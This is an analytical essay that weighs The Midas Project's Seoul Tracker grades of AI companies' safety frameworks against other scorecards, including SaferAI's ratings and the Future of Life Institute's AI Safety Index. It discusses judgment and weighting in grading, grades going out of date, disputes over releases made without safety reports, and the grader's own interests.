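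## Where the method can go wrong, and how other scorecards compare

Johnston called his grades "one opinionated take" when he launched the tracker. Nobody seems to have published a detailed critique of it since, but its design probably has some weaknesses. Several other groups have graded many of the same companies by different methods, and their results help show which weaknesses matter.

### How much depends on judgment

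A letter grade is hard to interpret unless the grader defines the letters. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defined its grades five months before the tracker launched. The rubric has seven criteria, such as how likely the company is to comply with its framework and whether third parties scrutinise it, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. On each criterion, a framework earns a B if it has "only minor areas for improvement" and a C if those areas are "notable". By that standard, Anthropic's B- looks generous, since The Midas Project thought every company's thresholds were vague and incomplete. But The Midas Project may have meant something different by a B, such as "better than most".

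Grading requires judgment even with definitions. Alaga and colleagues concede that many of their criteria are hard to measure objectively and that graders may struggle to tell six grades apart. They suggest surveying outside researchers or running a Delphi study, in which graders score a framework, discuss their reasons at a workshop and then revise their scores. They also suggest an audit by someone with access to confidential information and key staff, but a watchdog would need the company's consent for that.

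The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to the survey. Seven outside reviewers considered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, for nine companies. Each reviewer graded only the domains they knew, and the institute averaged the results, so a reviewer with unusual judgments affects a grade less than they would as the only grader. But the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers behind a C agreed.

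Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on how often careful graders disagree. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, two people independently answered 480 yes/no questions about companies' conduct. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the team settled the rest by discussion. Roughly half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. Choosing between a B- and a C+ is probably harder than answering these yes/no questions.

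Johnston's defence is that he was open about this and invited corrections. That is fair, but his caveat protects readers only if people who repeat his results include it, and the ITU did not. Publishing the reasons for each grade would help more, because readers could then check the grades themselves.

### Detail and weighting

SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, has taken this furthest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), by its researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues, scores twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotes from the framework, the researchers' reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

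This level of detail reveals gaps that scoring only five components would probably hide. Eight of the twelve companies scored zero for processes to discover kinds of risk not yet identified, and none promised to let outside testers report their findings without interference. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company which copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices already in use.

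The drawback is that the explanations run to more than 100,000 words, which few journalists or politicians will read. A short report card was a reasonable choice for a group that had only one full-time employee and wanted the public to notice.

Any overall grade also depends on how much each component counts. The Midas Project's press release doesn't explain how the tracker combines its components. Suppose a grader gives each of five components 2 points if complete, 1 if partial and 0 if missing.

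| Hypothetical company | Component scores | Total with equal weights | Total if the last two count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 5 | 7 |

Company A ranks first when all components have equal weight, but not when the last two count double. If those two were accountability and transparency, the ranking would depend on how much the grader values a good plan that nobody outside the company can check.

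Real rankings can change in the same way. Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governance. If the first two counted double, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by about 32% to 31%. Graders also disagree on the right weights. Alaga and colleagues leave their criteria unweighted and list this as a limitation, while the Future of Life Institute lets each reviewer decide what matters most within a domain.

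The tracker's verdicts largely avoid this problem, because a company has to fulfil every component to get the best one. Companies A and B would both get "partly fulfilled" whatever the weights. The letter grades do depend on the weights, so a small difference between two companies' grades means little.

### Kept promises and weak frameworks

The table compares the tracker's verdicts, as the third-party wiki lists them, with two later assessments of the same companies' frameworks. SaferAI scored the frameworks in force during 2025. The last column gives the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades for its "safety frameworks" domain, which does not cover five of the companies.

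| Company | Tracker's verdict, February 2025 | SaferAI's score | Institute's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fulfilled | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | Fulfilled | 33% | C+ |
| G42 | Fulfilled | 24% | – |
| Google | Fulfilled | 20% | C |
| Amazon | Fulfilled | 18% | – |
| Microsoft | Fulfilled | 18% | – |
| Meta | Partly fulfilled | 21% | C- |
| xAI | Partly fulfilled | 16% | D |
| Naver | Partly fulfilled | 10% | – |
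| Cohere | Partly fulfilled | 8% | – |

Amazon got the best verdict from the tracker but only the median score from SaferAI. It scored well on explaining how it decides whether to release a model (75%) but badly on identifying risks (11%). G42 came third overall, helped by its promise of annual external audits and its named governance board. But Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, so that score deserves some caution.

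The low scores don't prove the verdicts wrong, because SaferAI deliberately judges AI companies by the standards of industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which are much stricter than those in the Seoul text. The two assessments also agree fairly well on how the companies rank. The six "fulfilled" companies average 24.5% in SaferAI's ratings, and the four "partly fulfilled" ones average 13.8%. The only exception is Meta, which is "partly fulfilled" but scores higher than Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which are all "fulfilled".

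Timing partly explains the results for Meta and Google. SaferAI lowered several of Google's scores because of a new version of Google's framework, published seven months after the tracker's verdict. Stelling and colleagues also gave Meta credit for describing concrete threats and marked Google down for phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The institute's reviewers put Google ahead of Meta, although they worked from SaferAI's indicators and much of its evidence. Because of that overlap, agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it seems.

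Stelling and colleagues say that even the 65 criteria show only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is well designed. A company could score well for having a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model.

### What companies do after publishing

The study of the White House commitments is a useful comparison because it looked at what companies had done, which a framework can't show. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight promises to the US government, including to test models and protect their weights. Wang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes/no indicators and checked them against evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. Scores ranged from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI and averaged 53.3%.

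Under this method, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and some of them may protect their weights well but keep the details secret. Several companies also got full marks for watermarking audio and images without doing any, because they made no models that produce either. The same problem would arise with a Seoul signatory that has no frontier model.

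A dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to judge conduct against the Seoul text. Google released the model on 25 March 2025, six weeks after the tracker's launch, without a safety report. A Google product head said the release was "experimental" and the company had already tested the model, but Google had also opened it to all its free users. Google published a short report on 16 April. Twelve days later it added detailed test results and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

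In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter that called this a breach of the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter, argued in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google had violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly violated paragraph VIII by not explaining whether governments took part in the tests. Google had declined to answer when reporters asked about this directly.

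Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including the Seoul ones. It added that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks", including by the UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). But Google told TIME that it gave the institute the model only after releasing it. It named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

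The wording of paragraph I gives the complaint little support. Google says it ran its own tests before the release, and the text commits companies to considering outside results only "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII is a better basis, because a company that refuses to answer questions about outside testers is not explaining their role. Google did answer five months after the release. The critics are right that this was late, but the commitments set no deadline, so calling the delay an outright breach means reading one into them.

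OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without publishing a safety report, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", Nolan reported. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report, although it had promised in its draft framework to share test results. Stelling and colleagues add that Grok 4's cyberattack abilities exceeded thresholds in that draft, and that xAI removed those thresholds from the final version a month later.

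None of this could have affected the grades given in February 2025. Several companies had published their frameworks only days earlier, so there was little conduct to judge. The Future of Life Institute has an indicator for the Seoul commitments that tries to cover implementation. It lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", and those of OpenAI, Google and xAI as still in progress. But Anthropic's rating is based on the company's own survey answer, which is poor evidence of conduct.

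### Grades that go out of date

Johnston planned to keep the tracker current, and in May 2025 The Midas Project was still following xAI's missed deadline. It is unclear when the group last revised the grades. The ITU's tally from later that year still covers sixteen companies and matches the February press release, so it gives no evidence that the group had changed any verdicts or added the four companies that signed late. SaferAI has since scored the frameworks of two of those four, Nvidia (16%) and Magic (11%).

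Anthropic's B- is the clearest example of an old grade. It applied to version 2.0 of the company's policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The largest change came with version 3.0 in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be confident the model was safe. Firstpost reported that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

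Anthropic's new policy did add sections on a safety roadmap and on risk reports, with procedures for outside review of those reports. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with explaining its reasons at length, which Google and xAI had not done when they weakened their frameworks. But the blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think Anthropic broke its commitments.

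Anthropic's reasons for removing its pause rule matter less to a grader than what its policy still contains. The tracker probably gave Anthropic credit for that rule, which paragraph IV of the Seoul text calls for. If so, its removal puts the "fulfilled" verdict in doubt.

The same goes for other companies. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had left itself room to relax its requirements in response to competitors, Google had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had also backslid. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

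Some changes are easier to miss. In September 2025, Google made an apparent improvement by softening the disclaimer that had bothered Johnston, but Stelling and colleagues found that the same version made several thresholds less precise. One threshold had referred to a rate of AI progress such as twice that of 2020–2024, but now refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google also removed the names of the three internal councils that oversaw the framework, and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

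Old grades can also be too harsh. Google's new version covers harmful manipulation, and Meta has since added provisions on loss of control, which were largely missing from the framework the tracker graded. A February 2025 grade for Meta may therefore be too low for the range of risks Meta now covers and too high for its promise to stop.

### The grader's interests

The Midas Project campaigns for companies to behave better, and giving them high marks would leave it little to campaign about. Readers can reasonably suspect that the group resolves doubtful cases against the companies. It refuses industry money, which removes the temptation to grade leniently but not the temptation to grade harshly.

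The other scorecards offer little sign that The Midas Project graded unusually harshly. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a B- seventeen months later, the same grade as The Midas Project. That is only weak support, because the letters may mean different things and, as Axios noted, the institute is itself an advocacy group whose reviewers share serious concerns about advanced AI. The Midas Project's own verdicts are better evidence, because it passed six of the sixteen companies when a grader looking for reasons to fail them could have failed them all for vague thresholds.

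Independence also limits what outsiders can learn about a company. SaferAI presumably learned things about G42 by working on its framework, but it then had to grade a document it had helped write. The Future of Life Institute asks companies to fill in a survey, and only five of nine did so in 2026. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index's first edition. The Midas Project depends almost entirely on what companies publish or the press uncovers.

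An advocate's preferences can also affect which companies get attention. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had concentrated on Google because DeepMind is based in London, though it was worried about other companies too. The facts about Gemini in PauseAI's letter were mostly sound, but someone who read only the letter might think Google was the worst offender, when xAI had published no report on Grok 4. The Seoul Tracker is less vulnerable to this problem because it grades all sixteen companies on the same promise.

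That promise also makes the tracker's criteria harder for companies to dismiss. When Mistral got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, it told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This is a serious objection to the index, because the institute chose the standards itself. It is a weaker objection to the tracker, because Mistral had agreed to publish a safety framework and could have done so while still releasing its weights.
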